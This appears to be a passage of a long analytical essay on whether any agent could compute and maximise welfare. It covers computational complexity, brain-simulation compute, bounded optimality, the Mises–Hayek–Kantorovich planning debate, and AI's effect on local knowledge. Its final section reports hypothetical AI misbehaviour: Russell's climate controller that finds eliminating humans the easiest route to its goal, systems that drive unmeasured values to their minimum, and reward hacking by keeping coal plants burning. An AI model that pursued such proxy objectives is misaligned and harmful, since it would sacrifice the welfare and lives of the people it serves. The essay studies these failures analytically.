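With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads. Imagining the taste of each one, at one a second, would take 34 years. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take 37 years. Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, but that is the time at one a second.

The same arithmetic applies to a relief agency with a list of possible measures. Wells, mosquito nets and a new road may each help a village, but the road may also bring in a disease that makes the nets much more valuable. If the order matters too, because nets that arrive after the road are too late, the number of possibilities is larger still:

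| Measures on the list | Choosing one | Choosing a combination | Putting all of them in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 2.7 × 10³² |
| 60 | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁸¹ |

Checking every order of 30 measures at a billion a second would take about 8 million billion years.

The agency needs to check every combination only if any combination could have any value, because then the one it skips might be the best. In practice, each measure usually affects only some of the others. If the 30 measures fall into ten groups of three, and the groups don't affect one another, the agency can find the best choice within each group separately. Each group has eight possibilities, counting doing nothing, so the agency needs 80 evaluations instead of a billion. Other kinds of structure also help. For example, a planner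 who can describe an economy as a linear program can find the exact best plan in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Stenseke applies the same analysis to theories that judge actions by rules or by character, and finds that they mostly lead to intractable problems too. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. An agent that followed one of these theories instead of computing welfare would therefore still face hard calculations.

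### Predicting and planning without an oracle

Without an oracle, the agent has to work out the results of its choices. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each uncertain fact to the facts it directly influences. A full table of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no facts about a town would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but a network needs at most 800 numbers if each fact depends directly on no more than three others.

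Calculating exact probabilities from the network is easy if the arrows form a tree, but can be very slow otherwise. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every network would also give an efficient method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

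Approximation often takes far less work. To estimate how many people will be ill next year, an agent can simulate the town 10,000 times from its present state and count. This gives the probability of any one fact to within about one percentage point, however many facts the network contains. Reasoning backwards from evidence is much harder. Suppose the town's clinics report a pattern of symptoms that turns up in only one simulation in a million. To get 10,000 simulations that match the reports, the agent would need to run about 10 billion. Better methods exist for many networks, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

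NP-hardness doesn't determine how fast the difficulty grows. Many estimates of that growth relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 two AI-generated results refuted the hypothesis, one from Anthropic and one that OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The new methods are only slightly faster than exponential. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that methods of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker hypothesis, which remains plausible, still supports the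 usual way of proving that problems are hard. The refutation therefore makes no practical difference to an agent evaluating welfare.

An agent that always sees the complete state of its environment can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of states. But an environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states.

Planning is harder when the agent sees only part of the state, as it does with welfare. A plan must then specify an action for every series of observations the agent might make. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 2 billion plans for five steps and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that deciding whether any plan does better than a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is just as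 hard when the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden facts. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

### Simulating everyone

An agent might try to avoid some of these problems by simulating every person in detail. Published estimates of the computing power this would take differ by many orders of magnitude. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match what a human brain can do. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain's spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and simulating its electrical activity in detail about 10²².

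At the end of 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Genewein and colleagues report that chips' computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year, and spending on them by 2.5. At those rates, the total would have reached roughly 5 × 10²² operations a second by the end of 2026.

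| Model of each brain | Operations a second for one brain | For 8 billion brains | Multiple of the world's AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches its abilities | 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 160 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 160,000 |
| Detailed electrical activity | 10²² | 8 × 10³¹ | 1.6 billion |

The smallest figure is probably too low for this purpose, because a program could match human abilities without predicting what any particular person will do. All the figures are for simulation in real time, so simulating a thousand years in one year would take a thousand times as much computing power, and would produce only one possible future under one option. The agent would also have to scan every brain first, and simulate the bodies and surroundings that affect what people do.

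These obstacles might not last. If the growth rates continued, capacity would rise 160-fold in about four years and 1.6-billion-fold in about sixteen, though Genewein and colleagues warn that such trends are uncertain. One of Greenblatt's critics estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second. At that rate, less than a gram could run the most detailed simulation in the table in real time.

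More computing power wouldn't make the simulation exact, because small errors in the starting state would grow until the simulated people were leading different lives from the real ones. A detailed enough simulation might also contain real suffering, in which case the agent could cause a great deal of it just by evaluating a terrible option it then rejected.

A coarse model divides people into groups instead. With 100 ages, 2 sexes, 200 countries, 10 levels of income and 5 states of health, there are 2 million groups. If the model updates each group once a month, using 1,000 operations each time, simulating a thousand years takes 2.4 × 10¹³ operations. One H100 could in principle do this in about a fortieth of a second, and could run 10,000 possible futures in four minutes.

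The model saves computation by averaging, much as climate models average the weather over large blocks of air. It can't predict whether a particular child will have a happy life, and its forecasts for a thousand years ahead would be very unreliable however fast it ran. But it could estimate how many children would die over the next decade under each of two vaccination plans, which may be all an agent needs to choose between them.

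### Calculating only as much as the choice requires

The vaccination example illustrates the main reply to the claim that no agent can compute welfare. Hardness results usually concern exact answers or worst cases. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case would need. And an agent choosing between options only needs to know which is better, not exactly how good each one is.

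Suppose an agent calculates that moving a town away from a river is worth between 0 and 10, and that building a flood wall is worth between 50 and 80. The lowest value for the wall is higher than the highest value for moving, so the agent should build the wall. Further calculation could narrow both ranges, but it couldn't change the choice.

The value of a computation expresses this idea as a formula:

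value of computation = expected value of the choice after calculating − expected value of the choice now − cost of calculating

In the case of the wall, the first two terms are equal, so any calculation that costs something has a negative value.

Now suppose one option is worth 0 for certain, and the other is worth between −100 and 120, with every value in that range equally likely. The uncertain option is worth 10 on average, so an agent that stops here will choose it. But it might do better by calculating more:

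| What the agent finds out | Expected value of its choice | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10 | 0 |
| Whether the value is above 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Whether the value is above 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| The exact value | 32.7 | 22.7 |

Finding out whether the value is above 100 doesn't help, because the agent either keeps the option it would have chosen anyway or learns that the two options are equally good on average. Finding out whether the value is above 10 gives the agent nearly the whole benefit of the exact answer. If we subtract 5 for doing this calculation and 1,000 for doing the exact one, their net values are 17.5 and −977.3.

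Options can also be easy to compare when their ranges overlap. Two plans for a hospital might each be worth anything from −500 to 500, depending on whether there is a war. If the first plan saves 20 more lives than the second with or without a war, the agent can choose it by estimating that difference, without predicting whether there will be a war.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

An agent that always picks the most valuable computation must work out which one that is before it can start on the original problem. Simon had doubted that this could work. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, agree that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision. They also reject the more common standard that a program only has to reach the right answer eventually. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

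They propose to judge the agent's program rather than each action or calculation:

best program = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here E is the environment and V is the expected utility the program achieves in it, including any loss from thinking too long. An agent that runs the best program is bounded optimal. Designers can do the demanding calculations in advance, and the program can then follow simple rules that work well over many decisions. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the approach with an automated mail-sorting machine, and compare it with the shift in moral philosophy from judging single acts by their results to judging general policies.

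They also describe programs that come close to this standard without being given the deadline in advance. Such a program can run a method designed for one second, then one designed for two, then four, and so on, and keep the last answer it completed. Whenever the deadline comes, the method that produced that answer will have run for more than a quarter of the time available. A machine four times as fast would therefore do at least as well with this program as the original machine would with a method designed for the exact deadline.

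A real agent can achieve bounded optimality, but this doesn't ensure good results. If a pocket calculator were in charge of a planet, even the best program that fits on it could do terrible damage.

### When approximate answers are not enough

Comparing options is not always easier than evaluating them, which weakens the argument that an agent only needs to compare. Deciding whether any plan beats a given threshold is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the state, even though the answer is just yes or no. The agent may be able to compare two plans it already has but be unable to find out whether a much better one exists.

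The agent's ranges also have to contain the true values. If it estimates that a plan is worth 50 to 80 when the true value could be −1,000, comparing ranges gives it false confidence. Searching through many plans makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates are typically wrong by about 10. The highest estimate will be around 32, so the agent will prefer a worthless plan to a familiar one it knows is worth 20.

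With de Blanc's unbounded utility functions, there may be no finite range to compare. A finite range is also of little use if it includes both large gains and large losses and the agent lacks the computing resources to narrow it. The option worth between −100 and 120 looked good because the agent thought every value equally likely, which made the probability of a loss about 45%. If the agent had put that probability at 60%, and still thought all losses equally likely and all gains equally likely, the average would have been −6 instead of 10, and it would have chosen the other option. When a choice affects people for centuries, an agent may have no good reason to prefer either probability.

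## Central planning and the information needed to maximise welfare

Economists have argued for more than a century about whether one agent could ever get the figures it would need to calculate for a whole population. The agent they had in mind was a planning office that owns a country's factories and decides what each one makes. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) trace the debate back to 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that such an office couldn't calculate rationally.

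### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Suppose the office needs a power station. A dam takes more concrete, while a coal plant takes more steel and needs miners every year. To compare the two, the office has to express concrete, steel and labour in one unit. Where people buy and sell these things, the unit is money, because the price of steel reflects what it is worth to its other users. An office that owns all the steel never sells it, so the steel has no price. Mises (1920) concluded in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that rational calculation is impossible without private ownership of the means of production. In Robbins's terms, the office wouldn't know the opportunity cost of anything it used.

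The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that the office could set the prices itself. Factory managers would treat these prices as given and decide how much to buy and make. The office would raise the price of steel if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) notes that this procedure is already an algorithm, since a rule updates a list of prices after each round of observations. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve the equations in under half a second.

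In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) objected that nobody has all the information a planner would need. If the planner did have it, including a given set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But a shipper knows which lorries will travel half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Such facts are local and soon out of date. Some knowledge is also tacit, which means that people can use it but can't put it into words. For example, a bank manager may sense that a borrower is in trouble but be unable to list the signs.

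Using a computer, as Lange proposed, answers the objection that central planning requires too much calculation. Even a faster computer wouldn't answer Hayek's objection, which is that the planning office has no way to get the inputs. But one decision-maker can sometimes use information that is spread among many people. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction, where only the bidders know what the item is worth to them, but a single auctioneer collects the bids and works out who wins.

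### Planning as a linear programme

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find the best plan when every product uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Today this is called linear programming:

maximise c·x, subject to A·x ≤ b and x ≥ 0

Here x is the quantity of each good to make, c is the weight of each good in the objective, A is the amount of each input needed to make one unit of each good, and b is the amount of each input available.

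Suppose a town has 100 hours of labour and 180 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A crate of bread takes 1 hour and 3 kilowatt-hours, and a blanket takes 2 of each. The planners give a crate a weight of 3 and a blanket a weight of 4. Apart from making nothing, the possible plans have three corners, and a linear score always reaches its maximum at a corner:

| Plan | Crates of bread | Blankets | Hours used | Kilowatt-hours used | Score |
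|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread only | 60 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Blankets only | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 40 | 30 | 100 | 180 | 240 |

With one more hour of labour, the town would do best to make 39.5 crates and 30.75 blankets, for a score of 241.5. An extra hour is therefore worth 1.5, which is its shadow price. The same calculation gives a shadow price of 0.5 for a kilowatt-hour. If a jar of jam takes 1 hour and 1 kilowatt-hour, it uses resources worth 2, so the town should make it only if it adds more than 2 to the score.

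Shadow prices are opportunity costs, and the calculation produces them without a market or private owners. To that extent, Kantorovich had an answer to Mises. But the prices depend on the planners' weights and on the figures in A and b. If the planners gave bread a weight of 1 instead of 3, the best plan would be 50 blankets and no bread.

### How long a national plan would take

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell took Lange's side in *Calculation, Complexity and Planning* (1993). They estimated that a supercomputer of the time could calculate the direct and indirect labour needed for each of about 10 million products in minutes. Their estimate relied on most products using only a small fraction of the others as inputs, so that most entries in the table of inputs are zero. If each of 10 million products directly uses 600 others, one pass through the table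 takes 6 billion multiplications. Ten passes, each improving the approximation, take 60 billion multiplications, or one minute at a billion per second.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi got a very different answer. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, used the best guarantee for solving a linear programme with n variables and m constraints to within an error of ε. The number of operations is proportional to

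(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

The Soviet Union made some 12 million different products in 1983. Good software could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables. The time needed to solve the problem grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. If the original problem takes one second, the larger one takes about 1,000 years.

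The two estimates differ so much mainly because they are for different problems. Cockshott and Cottrell calculate what is needed to make a given product, and a planner can use the same method to check whether a chosen list of goods is feasible. Shalizi's planner, however, has to find the best list of goods.

Settling for an approximate plan saves little time, because computing time grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Accepting an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million cuts the time by two thirds. Calculating only the prices and letting factories do the rest doesn't help either, since as far as anyone knew in 2012, finding the prices was as hard as finding the plan. The whole calculation would take 1,000 seconds if the country could be split into 1,000 regions that didn't affect one another, but regions share labour, fuel and railways. Shalizi points out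 that a computer that ignored these links would act much like a firm in a market, and the same mismatches would result.

### Factories with fixed costs

Linear programming also assumes that the ten-thousandth blanket takes the same inputs as the first. Many activities need some inputs however little they produce. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a pilot and most of its fuel even if the plane is nearly empty. The set of possible plans is then non-convex, meaning that a plan halfway between two possible plans may be impossible. No general method finds the best plan quickly in such cases.

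Suppose the town must spend 20 hours setting up looms before it can make any blankets. The best plan is now 50 crates and 15 blankets, which scores 210. Without the looms the town can score only 180, so it should set them up. But at shadow prices of 1.5 and 0.5, each blanket uses resources worth 4 points, exactly what it adds to the score. That leaves nothing to cover the 20 hours of setup, which are worth 30 points. A factory that followed the prices would close, and the town would lose 30 points. Prices therefore no longer lead each factory to the right decision, and the planner has to compare plans with and without the looms. Each additional factory of this kind doubles the number of combinations to compare, and the Soviet Union had nearly 50,000 industrial establishments.

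Non-convexity is a problem for markets too. Shalizi notes that fixed costs, which are one source of it, undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient and tend to lead to monopolies. So non-convexity is a reason to doubt that any system finds the best plan, rather than a reason to prefer markets.

### The linear programming result of November 2026

In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming as an outstanding open question. Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that this answered the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's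 list.

Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. If the planners measured the labour for a blanket as 2.0000371 hours instead of 2, the method might need more steps, as well as having to multiply longer numbers. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

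In theory, a planner can find an exactly optimal linear plan in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the precision of the data. This doesn't by itself make national planning faster. The method behind Shalizi's 1,000-year estimate was already polynomial in the number of goods, and with 12 billion goods the number of steps can still be enormous. The result also doesn't cover fixed costs, because a problem that includes them is not a linear programme.

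OpenAI released another result on the same day about the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes by moving from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. It proves that the shortest route between two corners can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Huiberts thinks this has limited practical relevance, because real software doesn't follow the edges so strictly and the smallest example has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions.

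More important for welfare, every linear programming algorithm needs A, b and c as inputs. Someone still has to find out what factories can do (A) and what they have (b), and someone has to choose the weights in c. An exact solution is of little use if these numbers are wrong.

### When people lie to the planner

Collecting the numbers was hard work even when everyone was honest. *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and 10% on the model. But factory managers also had reasons to lie. Their superiors punished those who missed their targets and promoted those who exceeded them, so managers benefited from having easy targets.

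Suppose the manager of the blanket factory claims that a blanket takes 4 hours of labour when it really takes 2. The planners' best plan then changes from 40 crates and 30 blankets to 52 crates and 12 blankets. The factory gets 48 hours for work that takes 24, and the town's score falls from 240 to 204. The lie also lowers the shadow price of labour from 1.5 to 0.6 and raises that of electricity from 0.5 to 0.8, so the planners will misjudge any proposal to make something else. They cannot detect the mistake from the mathematics, because the plan is optimal for the numbers they were given.

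Targets can also distort what factories make. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, notes that a factory judged by the number of its products does better to make ten million defective ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review treats this as secondary to the Soviet economy's main weakness in the novel, which is that goods and resources went to the wrong places.

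Some narrow problems have a good mathematical way to deal with lying, although Shalizi writes that there is none. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a generator is worth 10 to one clinic and 7 to another, and both bid honestly, the first gets it for 7. The second could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something it values at 7, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But the auction reveals only what each clinic would pay, which depends on its budget and on how many patients the generator would save. The method also doesn't extend easily to 12 billion goods whose values depend on one another.

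### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

A planner may no longer have to rely on managers' reports. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns much local knowledge into data that can be sent to headquarters, and lets headquarters process far more data at once. Hayek's shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now predict this from its sales records. As early as the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give away samples.

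Their formal model compares two ways of running a firm with N local managers, each in charge of one asset, such as a café. Under central ownership, headquarters can process only K of the assets. For those it processes, coordination multiplies the value of each manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working alone can get a share α of the value that this effort would have in partnership with headquarters. When the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more if

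λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, λ must be above about 15 if headquarters can process information from only 10 cafés. If AI lets it process information from all 100, λ must be above only about 1.5. The formula applies only if local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, the model supports local ownership, which Hayek also favoured.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that some knowledge may stay out of reach. Records cover common cases well but rare ones poorly, and unusual personal tastes are hard to predict. They expect these gaps to shrink as AI improves.

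Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that knowledge can also move in the other direction. A café chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply, and AI could make it available to the owner of a single café, who would then need the chain less. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right to question this, because a firm can judge a central decision by its profits, while an economy has no comparable measure of success.

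Others think AI leaves Hayek's argument intact. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* argues that AI doesn't make central planning viable for a country or even a firm. The AI company Thinking Machines took a similar view in a statement that DBx (2026) quoted approvingly on the blog *Cafe Hayek*. The company described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by the people who acquired it at work, and thought a centralised intelligence would have as much trouble gathering it as a central planner would.

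Cosmos Institute gives the most detailed argument, using the example of the bank manager. A system could learn from recordings of her meetings, but somebody first has to decide what to record, and the system can't learn from the handshake and the pauses if they are left out. The manager also risks her reputation on the loan and can ask questions to test her suspicions. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that cars now drive themselves, although Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. It replies that driving is a matter of movement and perception, whereas deciding on a loan depends on understanding people.

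The example of driving nevertheless weakens the general claim, because it shows that knowledge nobody can put into words may still be learnable from records of what people do. A bank could test whether this is also true of lending by comparing how well the manager and the system each predict which of a thousand borrowers will default. If the system did better, it wouldn't matter that it missed the handshakes. But this test needs loans that somebody has actually made, and Hayek also claims that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until people try things.

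### Preferences that form in the act of choosing

In 1979 Sony launched the Walkman, a portable tape player that couldn't record. Its market research had consistently found no demand for one. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita went ahead because he had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because its existence was part of what made people want it.

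The Walkman example supports markets less than it seems to. Morita made a correct prediction from what he saw people do, before anybody had bought a Walkman, and a planner with good records might have made the same one. The planner could have confirmed it only by making some Walkmans and offering them to people. A planning office could run such trials, but it would then be collecting its data by letting people choose.

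Simulations of planning largely leave this out. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central and more dispersed ways of allocating goods, but it fixes the amounts of input that each product needs. The paper acknowledges that the institutions it simulates don't yet face a common problem of discovery.

Changing preferences are a problem for defining the objective as well as for prediction. If people's wants depend on what the plan gives them, the planner has to decide whether to satisfy their current wants or the ones they will have afterwards. Counting the later wants raises the same problem as Parfit's drug example.

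### Who chooses the weights

Even with fixed preferences, somebody has to supply the weights in c. A planner who set one weight a second would need 380 years to cover 12 million goods in 1,000 places. Kantorovich avoided this task by fixing the proportions of the goods, such as four crates of bread to every three blankets, and making as much as possible in those proportions, but planners still have to choose the proportions.

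Voting doesn't solve this. Citizens could vote on short summaries of rival plans, but as Shalizi points out, officials would then have to fill in billions of details, and those choices express values just as much as the summary does. A dictator would also have to delegate the details, since one person couldn't set them all. AI could help by estimating what each citizen would choose, which would supply billions of weights that no official has time to set. It would still need a rule for combining the preferences of people who disagree.

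Markets also involve a choice of weights. They respond to demand backed by money, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's hunger. Shalizi concludes that prices would be a better guide to people's needs if everyone had comparable amounts to spend.

Shalizi also argues that even a plan everyone had voted for would need feedback, because people guess what they want and how it will turn out, and they are often wrong. Sales and unsold stock pass this information back to producers without anyone having to keep track of it all, and he knew of no other mechanism that did this as well. Digital records can give a planner much of the same information, but only after people have had a chance to refuse what the planner offers.

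### Computing power and the remaining obstacles

Shalizi wrote in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, that Kantorovich's kind of planning is entirely possible when the planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited scope. The scope can grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues report that AI chips' computing power per dollar increases 1.5-fold a year. If computers' speed increased at that rate, it would rise a thousandfold in about 17 years, and the plan that would have taken 1,000 years to compute would take one. Problems with fixed costs remain an exception, because no foreseeable computer could check every combination of 50,000 factories.

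For linear plans, then, computation was the smaller obstacle. More computing power doesn't make managers honest, reveal whether people will like a product that doesn't exist yet, or settle how much weight bread should get relative to blankets. AI may reduce the first two problems by measuring more and predicting better, but better measurement can't remove the third, because it isn't caused by a lack of information.

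An optimiser whose only goal is to maximise computation is in a much better position than a planner trying to maximise welfare. Like a firm seeking profit, it has a clear objective, and it can measure energy and processor speed with its own instruments. It might therefore plan the use of a whole planet competently. If the same system had to make the inhabitants' lives go well, it would lack many of the numbers it needed.

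Such a system could make up for part of this by leaving many decisions to the inhabitants. It could give everyone a similar budget, let them choose what to buy, and change its plans when goods went unsold. It would then benefit from knowledge that it lacked and that the inhabitants might be unable to express. But people's choices don't always reflect what is good for them. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may still buy a packet every day.

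## Climate control and the social cost of carbon

Kantorovich's planners had to choose a weight for every good in the economy, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a machine with only one quantity to control. Wells's *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* quotes a BBC radio interview in which Russell describes a future climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. The system calculates that the easiest way is "to get rid of all the human beings".

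The air now contains about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from 280 before industry. The excess weighs about 1,200 billion tonnes, and people emit another 42 billion or so each year. If the controller has a century to remove the excess, and we ignore what oceans and forests absorb or release, it must take roughly this much out of the air each year, in billions of tonnes:

| Option | New emissions | Share of the old excess | Total |
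|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on as now | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| People give up nearly all fossil fuels | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| No people | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Removing people doesn't complete the controller's task, because much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries. But it leaves the controller with the least work, and the controller doesn't need accurate figures to work this out, because the options rank the same whether people emit 20 billion tonnes a year or 80 billion. Like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second theorem, the controller is indifferent to people, so it needs only a rough estimate of what they emit and no estimate of how well they live.

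Russell adds that a ban on killing wouldn't be enough, since the system might convince people to have fewer children. South Korean women already have fewer than one child each on average. If women everywhere had one, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, with 30 years to a generation, the last person would be born in about a thousand years.

### An objective that leaves something out

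The designers could add a rule about birth rates and then discover another gap. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when gaps like these must eventually leave people worse off. The world in its model has L attributes. People want more of each one, and each has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the system keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

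Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they simply add the four together. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the objective. With some invented starting values and a minimum of zero, the system might take this path:

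| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system helps, because revenue and engagement were too low. In the last step it raises its own score by 0.14 while the designers lose 1.86.

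Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little further to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable.

Their second theorem shows that the system will eventually push people below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Here, compactness means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while people stay at least that well off. This second condition holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as people get more of it. It fails if a gain in one attribute always makes up for an equal loss in another and the system can swap them one for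 one, since the swaps then never lower total utility.

The main question for Russell's controller is therefore whether a better climate could make up for everything else people would lose. Lowering carbon dioxide from 281 to 280 parts per million is worth very little to anyone, and no climate could compensate people for their own deaths.

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective also gives M/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent scores highest by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a climate controller with a small reward for each tonne of carbon it captures might keep coal plants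 burning so that it always has more to capture.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the system can keep every attribute missing from its objective exactly as it was, any rise in its score is a real gain. But this is hard when the list of things people value is long and partly unknown. The other remedy is for people to keep updating the objective to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so the designers chose the right objective to begin with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should switch the system off.

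This second remedy works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires them to know how much a small change in each attribute adds to their welfare. Climate economists have spent more than thirty years trying to estimate one such quantity.

### Following one tonne

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the net harm to society from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) that this value should in principle cover every future effect, good or bad, including changes in crop yields, deaths, floods, migration and the risk of conflict. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual calculation as four steps, which can be illustrated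 by following one tonne through a simplified example.

The calculation starts by projecting population, income and emissions, because an extra tonne does more damage in a hotter, richer and more populous world. Rennert and colleagues combine statistical models with experts' judgements to project these as far as 2300. Their middle projection has world population peaking at 11 billion around 2130 and falling to 7.3 billion by 2300, but the range for 2300 runs from 2.8 billion to 21 billion. For simplicity, the example here assumes that world output is $130 trillion a year and grows by 1.5% a year, and that the planet stays 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

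Next, a climate model estimates how much the extra tonne warms the planet. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, is 0.45 °C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. One tonne therefore adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree.

A damage function then converts warming into lost income. DICE, a model that the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990, has a very simple one. In the version that Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the share of output lost is approximately

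Ω = 0.00344 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees, so 3 °C of warming reduces output by 3.1%. Starting from 2 °C, damages rise at a rate of about 1.4% of output per degree, or $1.8 trillion a year. The warming from one tonne therefore does about 80 cents of damage a year.

The last step, discounting, turns the damage in all future years into a single value today:

SCC = Σₜ Dₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Dₜ is the damage the tonne does in year t, and r is the discount rate. If the 80 cents grows in line with output for 300 years, the results at two discount rates are:

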